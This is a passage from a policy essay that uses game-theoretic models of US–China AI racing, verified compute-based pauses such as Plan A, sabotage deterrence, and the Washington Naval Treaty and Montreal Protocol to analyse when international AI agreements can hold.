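The result depends on both countries earning more from joint restraint than from joint acceleration before AGI arrives. That could be true if they waste money trying to outdo each other, but it's doubtful if faster development also brings better products. The model also assumes that both countries have the same beliefs. If Washington expects AGI in two years and Beijing expects it in twenty, they may disagree about whether cooperation is worthwhile.

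Repetition can also make cooperation harder. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) models a contest in which the two powers end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play strengthens their incentives to compete, as does the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation might appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

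### Why a state might race at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a bleaker result. He considers two states close to being able to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the AGI is safe, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each state, and I the cost of deployment. The state that comes second gets a share S of a safe prize. The payoffs are

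First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with coming second. Going first is better if V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], whatever D is. But going first is worth more than nothing only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. States therefore race at an expected loss when

I/[(1 − 2S)π] < V < [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

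In what Tan calls the "suicide region", the prize is large enough to make first place better than second but too small to make up for the danger.

Suppose π = 0.8, D = 500, I = 10, V = 100 and the winner takes everything (S = 0). Going first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −100. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first, even though it expects to lose 30. With these numbers, the range covers prizes from 12.5 to 137.5. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

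Tan infers that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But his comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which is presumably worth about 0 to each. A state that expected its rival to wait would rather wait and get 0 than deploy and get −30, so inside Tan's range the states are in a trust dilemma. Tan is right that a promise doesn't change the payoffs, but in a trust dilemma it can work by changing what each state expects of the other. In the example, a state should wait if it is more than 70 per cent confident that its rival will.

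A worse catastrophe can then help an agreement hold. With a prize of 150 and D = 500, deploying is worth 10, so a state would deploy even if its rival were certain to wait. With D = 1,000, deploying is worth −90, so the state would wait if its rival did. As Tan's range widens, an agreement could therefore hold in more cases.

Two things limit this more hopeful reading. First, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given because the race has already begun, and a government that shares this belief has no reason to trust its rival to pause. Second, the pause may have a foreseeable end. If the prize keeps growing, or AGI gets safer, deploying will eventually be worthwhile even if the rival would keep pausing. Each state will then want to deploy just before the other, and because both can foresee this, each will want to move earlier still, until the pause collapses.

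Tan therefore prefers measures that change the payoffs. A state could post a large deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. But to make the leader weigh the damage to both states, the deposit would have to be twice D, and Tan concedes that no one could post that much against global ruin. The other measure is to share the prize. In the example, a state stops preferring first place once the loser is guaranteed about 44 per cent of the prize. Such a promise would be hard to believe if, as Tan assumes, the winner would dominate everyone else.

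### Whose fear counts

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies signed that May. In polls from the same year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. President Biden then signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and several set up safety institutes.

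This shows that many people were afraid in 2023, but it is weak evidence that fear had risen by 2026. Almost all of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and measuring a trend requires asking the same question more than once. The political evidence is also mixed, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Newer polls suggest that the public is worried. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. In an October 2025 poll by Yahoo News and YouGov, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 43 per cent of 2023, which measured concern rather than perceived likelihood. The polls also provide little evidence about C, the variable that Roussel and colleagues believe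 is rising, because C measures how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely it is.

A moratorium depends on the fears of whoever can order one. In the United States that is mainly the president and Congress, and Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026. Xi Jinping has spoken of keeping AI under human control, but he risks little by saying so. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Their fear could lead them to slow their own companies, and it might influence Washington, but they can't commit a government. Voters' fear matters if it changes who gets elected or what officials dare to do. Even then, a pause might not outlast the next presidential election.

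In the worked example, the follower needs a C of 2.8 to join a pause, while the leader needs only 0.39. So if the United States is ahead, a joint pause is more likely to fail because Chinese leaders aren't afraid enough than because American leaders aren't. Whether the United States would pause alone depends on how afraid American leaders are. Abraham and colleagues stress that each government also has to know that the other is afraid, or it will keep expecting a race.

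Fear can also speed up a race if each state mainly fears the other's AI. Tan shows that a government which trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference in the probability of safety. In his example, a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70. Coming second is then worth −150 instead of −100, and the state needs to be 80 per cent confident of its rival's restraint, instead of 70, before it holds back. Warnings about reckless Chinese developers could therefore make Washington race harder, while evidence that American developers can't control their own systems would give it a reason to stop.

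## A verified pause between a leader and a follower

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state decides once whether to race or pause. A real pause would last for years, and either state could start cheating at any point. Whether the pause held would depend on how long a secret programme needed to succeed and whether the other state could find it and respond first.

Plan A, which the non-profit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is probably the most detailed proposal for such a pause. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers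 think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

The plan assumes that neither country trusts the other, so it relies on controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors at the factories can ensure new chips go to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

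### Catching a leader that has stopped

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out in *Agreements Have a Clock* what such a pause would need in order to hold. His model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap between them each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

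(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and owes 80 per cent of its progress to learning from the leader. By this formula, it needs 12 months to catch up. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, so it has to finish catching up through its own, slower research. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

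Nobody has measured the 80 per cent. Gan infers it from two AI Futures Project figures, the 12 months and a lag of four to eight months. A four-month lag would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 per cent.

A leader that pauses alone can therefore wait about a year before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same distance to cover and better equipment. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls:

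| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Months until it catches the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within this time. Inspectors who usually need ten months to find a secret programme would be quick enough at the start of the pause and too slow a year later, even though the leader's visible lead hadn't changed. (Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader.)

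### What monitoring must do, and what it may cost

The detection lag was fixed in the bargain between two companies, but here the countries can shorten it by monitoring more intensively. The intensity of monitoring, m, is the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. If a country's breach takes w months to succeed, the probability that it goes undiscovered for that long is e^(−mw).

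Let T be a country's payoff from cheating undetected, C its payoff if both comply and R its payoff if both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

A country also won't sign if monitoring costs it more than it gains from the deal. If each unit of m costs k, then km can be at most C − R. An agreement is possible only if a single level of monitoring meets both conditions for both countries.

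In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe, which leaves nothing of value, has a 10 per cent chance if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. So

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

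R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race.

The logarithm is 0.383, so m must be at least 0.032 at the start of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan sets k at 27, so the countries will pay for an m of up to 1.5/27, or 0.056, and an agreement is possible. The minimum m rises as the catch-up time falls, and it reaches 0.056 in month 18.9, when the follower needs only 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would gain enough from the deal to pay them.

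To deter cheating, inspectors need to find a secret programme in time in only 32 per cent of cases, because a successful cheat gains 0.7 and a failed one loses 1.5. But few presidents would sign a treaty under which a Chinese breakout would succeed about two times in three, even if the gamble looked bad to Beijing. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal. Even if both spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

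Monitoring doesn't rule out a race either. A country that expects its rival to advance still does better by advancing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, where a pause works only if each government expects the other to comply.

### How long the agreement can last

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
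|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The country that was cheated needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance more attractive without changing the other payoffs. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises C to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

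Cooperation doesn't break down in month 31.8, because from then on the leader would restart on schedule, at the end of the example's 36-month pause, before a cheat could catch up. But Plan A's pause is to last 60 months. By month 31.8 the catch-up time has already fallen to 4.2 months, and even with monitoring at half cost, the agreement needs at least 3.45. Unless its terms changed along the way, the agreement would probably break down before the 60 months were over.

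Gan suggests detection standards that tighten over time, or an earlier restart. The countries could also stop adding computing power. *additional research for plan a*, a list of follow-up questions, raises the possibility of holding back AI mainly by limiting computing power instead of algorithms, on the grounds that this is easier to enforce. In Gan's model, that would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

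### If one country wants something else

Gan gives both countries the same values. Simple arithmetic from his formulas shows what happens if control is worth more or less to the follower, while the leader's values stay as they were:

| Value of control to the follower | Follower's T, C and R | Shortest workable catch-up time | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8, 3.4, 1.6 | 10.4 months | About month 6 |
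| 4 | 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 3 | 2.4, 2.05, 0.7 | 4.6 months | About month 30 |
| 2 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 | None | Never |

A more ambitious follower is harder to deter, so the agreement ends sooner. A less ambitious one extends it by almost a year, but the agreement fails if the follower has too little ambition. In the last row, the follower gains nothing by cheating. But if the leader cheats, the follower gets 0.4 from restarting the race and 0.6 from letting the leader go ahead. The leader can foresee that the follower won't restart the race, so it cheats. With Gan's numbers, this happens whenever control is worth less than about 2.7 to the follower.

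In Roussel and colleagues' example, by contrast, a state that cared little about supremacy made a joint pause easier, because its rival preferred to pause and only needed reassurance. The leader in Gan's model would rather cheat, so it needs a partner that will respond to cheating. A China that wanted only better factories might keep the agreement but do little to enforce it. A China that didn't want AGI but feared an American one would have more reason to enforce it, because the model defines the value of control as the difference between having it and seeing the rival have it. Fear therefore raises that value just as ambition does.

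The date also depends on what each country expects from a race. If a race would leave the leader with 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and Gan finds that the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it moves to month 2.9.

Agreement is harder when the countries are closer in the race. At the very start, a follower six months behind with the same computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper. If the two are tied, a cheat is ahead immediately, so a deal is possible only if a lead of less than about seven months isn't decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down was easiest from a tie, but their main result assumes that each side sees the other's progress immediately.

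This is awkward for Plan A, in which both countries are supposed to raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate before the pause and make the resulting AI available to everyone. By 2035 they would probably be close to equal, and in Gan's model that is when they most need good monitoring.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumes the cost of monitoring, the chances of catastrophe in the payoffs and the follower's 12 months to respond. These assumptions affect the figure of month 18.9, but not the general result that growing computing power shortens the time to respond.

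The payoffs are also based on a milder danger than the AI Futures Project fears, and a greater danger doesn't simply make a pause more stable. In Gan's simulation of the project's scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a 36-month joint pause lowers this to 2.3 per cent. At those risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower would know it. Its threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

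The low risk after a pause also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI as well. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent instead of 7, because the follower eventually restarts with less safety research behind it.

Gan may be too pessimistic about what a follower could achieve by cheating. He treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. But in his example, even if the leader ignored the breach and restarted on schedule, it would still be the first to build AI better than the best human scientists. The follower gains only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it lets the follower do something the leader can't later undo.

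The AI Futures Project is much less worried about secret programmes. It calculates that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two estimates are compatible because Gan's cheat continues its normal research programme and only has to catch up with a rival that has stopped, whereas the hidden programme in Plan A has few chips and has to go well beyond the frontier. Which case negotiators should worry about depends on whether a country could secretly misuse the chips in its licensed data centres.

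If a country abandoned the agreement openly, it could use all of its chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A, because both countries would have accumulated computing power during the pause. This matters little to someone who already expects a race to be fatal, but for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and doubts that progress would explode without a pause, a failed pause could be much worse than none. The AI Futures Project recognises the problem and in response proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", a name that implies both sides would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed.

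### What inspectors can check

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as they were allowed into the data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Secure devices on the chips could report the chips' locations remotely, but in June 2025 such devices were at least two years away. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so tracking new chips from the factory appears more effective than searching for undeclared data centres.

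Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A company can legitimately use a large data centre to answer customers' questions, and inspectors have to distinguish this from training a forbidden model. They could limit how much data the racks of chips exchange, because large training runs normally need far more traffic between racks than answering questions does. They could also repeat a random sample of the declared computations and compare the results. If they repeated one in a thousand, a company that falsified 5,000 would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time.

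Much of this equipment still has to be built and tested. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that countries could quickly add to existing data centres, but it is a working paper, published to find out where other researchers disagree. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a first fully verifiable data centre and funding research on the tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one or two years, which would be soon enough for an agreement in 2029 but not for one next spring.

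A government can show inspectors its declared data centres, but even perfect inspections of them wouldn't prove that it had no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main challenges. Inspectors would also need access to models that companies use internally and haven't released. Gan's cost of monitoring covers only the resources spent on it, not what a country risks by letting a rival inspect it.

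Algorithms leave a bigger gap in verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large AI projects need so much hardware. A researcher can memorize a better training method and leave with it. Plan A would make research transparent to both sides, while a rival draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban dangerous research by law. Compliance with either would be much harder to check than the number of chips.

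Better algorithms also make the count less useful. If a dangerous model one day needs no more hardware than a university laboratory owns, a government could hide the computers almost anywhere. Astral Codex Ten concludes that agreements between countries that distrust each other would then be impossible. This is one of its reasons for using the pause within a decade or two.

Inspectors can't account for every copy of a model once its weights have been published. A treaty could forbid new releases above a certain capability, but a secret programme could start from any model already released. If the best open model was four months behind the frontier when the pause began, no country with enough hardware to run it would be much more than four months behind.

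### Threatening sabotage instead

A state could also try to prevent a breakout without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025, in a scheme modelled on nuclear deterrence and called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Katzke and Futerman treat a state's incentive to attack a rival's project as a danger of racing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states could turn that incentive into a stable system of deterrence.

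Deterrence of this kind has one clear advantage over Plan A. It doesn't require an agreement, so it could restrain even a government that preferred racing to any joint pause.

The main objection is that rivals can't reliably see how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such monitoring is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and expects a breach to be noticed, and without a treaty there are no inspectors to notice one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may not stop a project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the scheme would also need AI projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for a rival government to watch and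 disrupt. Both conditions would be hard to meet at once, because a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to tighten its security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the arrangement would work only if both governments already believed in it. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making projects easier to complete. Sabotage risks escalation, though they acknowledge that an unrestrained race does too.

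Inspections could supply some of the information that deterrence lacks, and in principle the threat could reduce the amount of inspection needed. Suppose that in Gan's example, a country caught cheating in time ended up with 0 instead of 1 because the other country disabled its project. The monitoring needed to deter cheating would fall by about a third, and cooperation could be supported until about month 31 instead of month 18.9. But inspectors in the model never raise false alarms. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race, or lead to an attack on a data centre that might start a war.

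## Past treaties between parties with different aims

No two countries have yet let each other's inspectors into their AI data centres, so evidence on how such agreements fare must come from other technologies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 are especially useful because the parties to each wanted different things.

### Three navies in one ocean

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States wanted a navy equal to Britain's and an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan. Britain wanted to protect the sea routes of its empire. Japan wanted to be safe from an American attack in its own part of the Pacific.

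Britain, Japan and the United States also all wanted to save money. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) recounts that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, Japan's prime minister hoped that lower military spending would leave him a small surplus, and Senator William Borah led opposition to a naval build-up in Congress. So the treaty shows that rivals can agree despite different aims, but not that they can agree without any common interest.

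In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates in Washington by naming the ships that each country should give up. Under his plan, the United States would have given up 846,000 tons of existing and unfinished ships, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The American share was 45 per cent of the total, but the offer was less generous than it looked because Congress might not have paid to finish the ships anyway. Still, if Britain and Japan had refused, President Harding would have found it easier to get a large naval programme through Congress, and British and Japanese leaders believed they would lose a race to build ships. The three powers eventually scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships.

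The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy also signed and were allowed 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. It accepted 60 per cent once the three powers agreed not to build or strengthen bases in much of the western Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japanese islands such as Formosa (now Taiwan), but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands. An American fleet attacking Japan would have had to fight thousands of miles from its nearest major base, so Japan needed fewer ships to feel safe.

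### Trading one issue for another

Negotiation theorists call this issue linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observe that most of the famous attempts at it came from countries trying to extend their power in one area to another. They add a friendlier reason for linkage, taken from the economics of exchange: if two parties value two matters differently, each can yield on the one it cares about less. These invented numbers show how that could have worked in Washington:

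| | Gain to the United States | Gain to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Japan accepts 60 per cent | 5 | −3 |
| Nobody strengthens bases in the western Pacific | −2 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Japan would have refused the ratio without the freeze, and the United States would have refused the freeze without the ratio. Together, the two terms leave each country 3 better off without either paying the other, unlike the bargain between an AGI company and an open company, which requires a payment.

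If the United States had lost 6 from the freeze instead of 2, the package would have left it worse off by 1, and linkage alone wouldn't have been enough. Japan could still have secured the deal with a side payment of between 1 and 3, because the two countries together would have gained 2.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) points out that adding an issue can also ruin a deal that would otherwise succeed. Suppose two countries would each gain 1 by exchanging reports of accidents, but one insists on tying this to a tariff cut that would give it 3 and cost the other country 4. The other country would lose 3 overall, so it refuses the package, and neither country gets the accident reports.

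Adding parties usually makes an agreement harder to reach, but Sebenius describes a case in which it makes one possible. Suppose a business is worth 100 on average but might turn out to be worth much less. The owner would sell it for 90, but a more cautious buyer would pay only 80, so there is no sale. If four such buyers split the business equally, each bears a quarter of the risk. By Sebenius's formula, their combined discount for risk falls from 20 to 5, so together they would pay up to 95. Several governments sharing the uncertain cost of a treaty would be in a similar position.

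Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, study a difficulty with linking treaties among many countries. A treaty to cut pollution benefits everyone, including countries that don't sign, and many therefore stay out. Negotiators could tie it to a pact on joint research whose benefits go only to members, but some countries that would have joined the research pact may then stay out of both. If ten countries would join a separate research pact and three would join a separate pollution treaty, a linked treaty with six members would gain three countries for pollution control and lose four for research. Countries that care mainly about research might reasonably vote against the link, and in their model one such vote blocks it.

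### Why countries refuse inspectors

The Washington treaty did not provide for inspections. Capital ships were huge, took years to build and stood in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could detect violations. A country might have hidden a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of a new battleship.

The same powers never managed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and nobody could reliably tell from outside which they were making. Inspectors could have told, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how little war material it had, because France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

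Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are so rare, they argue, since a state can relieve its rivals' fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help an attacker.

The model has one state that might secretly arm and a rival that watches it. In an invented example, the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Open conflict, meaning war or an arms race, would give the rival 6 and the state 2.5, and waste the remaining 1.5. If the state managed to arm, it could demand 7. A deal saves the 1.5 (call this S), which the rival can use to reward the state for complying. The state would gain 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 (call this G) by arming instead of ending up in conflict.

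Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't yet succeeded, k the programme's cost per period, and δ the weight that both give to the next period. The rival can keep the state honest if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left-hand side is the reward the state risks losing, and the right-hand side is what it expects to gain by arming. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1, τ must be at least 41 per cent.

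If spying is enough to deter cheating, the two states don't need inspectors. If it isn't, inspectors might deter it, but their findings could also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict. Under Coe and Vaynman's second condition, no division of the 10 will satisfy both states once those findings raise the rival's conflict payoff from 6 to more than about 6.7. A deal therefore needs a level of inspection that deters cheating and is still safe for the inspected state, and sometimes no such level exists.

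Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. They attribute the obstruction to an American campaign to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and question the office that had concealed the weapons programmes and was also in charge of his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

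During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear arsenals failed, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement because satellites could by then count missiles in fixed silos. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to track. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting them "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty succeeded with a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at a factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

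Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. People also judge the danger of inspections differently. By the late 1980s, Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

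*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspections more dangerous because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. States failed to control almost every technology that was both widely used and hard to tell from its civilian version, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman also worked on the previous study, so this one isn't an independent check, but it covers many more technologies.

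### How the naval limits ended

The Washington treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so some of the competition shifted to those ships. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, but one in London in 1930 stopped it for a few years. Still, Coe and Vaynman find that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade.

The Washington Naval Treaty ended through open withdrawal rather than secret cheating. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Maurer and Maurer blame the Depression, which turned Americans inward. Japan's naval leaders had accepted a smaller fleet because they expected to lose an arms race with the United States, but their successors concluded that American wealth hardly mattered if Congress wouldn't spend it on ships.

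A concession is worth little to a country that expects the same restraint without an agreement. In the table above, if Japan had stopped expecting the Americans to build bases and its gain from the freeze on them had therefore fallen from 6 to 2, the whole package would have been worth −1 to Japan, and Japan would have left.

Japan's departure from the talks didn't greatly alarm the other powers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, British and American leaders were convinced that they would win any new race. President Roosevelt at first held back in the hope that Japan would return. By the time he ordered a fleet that Japan could never match, Japan had a head start in building. It attacked in 1941, before the new American ships could overtake its navy. The leading party in a race may therefore lose a lot by responding slowly when an agreement fails, even if it is confident of winning.

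### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies once used widely in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. All countries benefit from the ozone layer whether or not they help to protect it, so each had a reason to leave the work to others.

The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and wanted the world to cut CFCs by about 95 per cent in stages. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported a lot of CFCs, preferred to cap production capacity. Developing countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and wanted cheap refrigeration. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first.

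DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. A rule that applied only in the United States would have helped its foreign competitors. A worldwide rule would also create a market for substitutes, which few customers would have bought without regulation because they cost more than CFCs. DuPont could therefore support the treaty for commercial reasons, even if it cared less about the ozone layer than the diplomats did.

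Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Later amendments brought the date for a complete phase-out forward to 1996.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could wait ten years before complying. The delay made joining cheaper but didn't pay for new factories and equipment, so in London in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance. It had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have kept paying since, and agreed on $965 million for 2024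 to 2026.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later restrictions covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This is the kind of linkage that Carraro and Marchiori describe. A country can benefit from a healthier ozone layer without signing, but members can exclude it from trade. They cite Barrett, who proposed threatening trade sanctions to deter free-riding on environmental treaties.

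The threat of lost trade gets stronger as more countries join. Suppose complying with the treaty costs a country 4, and staying out costs it 0.5 in lost trade for each trading partner that has joined. The country does better to stay out while fewer than eight of its partners are members, and to join once more than eight are. The first members need other reasons to join, and a fund can help bring in enough of them to reach eight. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

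The Montreal Protocol is stronger evidence than the naval treaty that parties with different aims can agree. The United States wanted deep cuts in CFCs, DuPont wanted customers for its substitutes, and China wanted help paying for new technology. But nobody wanted a damaged ozone layer, and no country had to give up refrigeration.

### What carries over to AI

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Washington treaty to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It compares Japan's exit with the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and attributes both to difficult verification and how little a party loses by defecting. This explanation fits the Soviet case much better. Japan gave two years' notice, and the other parties could watch its shipyards in the meantime. They were slow to respond even though they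 could see what was happening.

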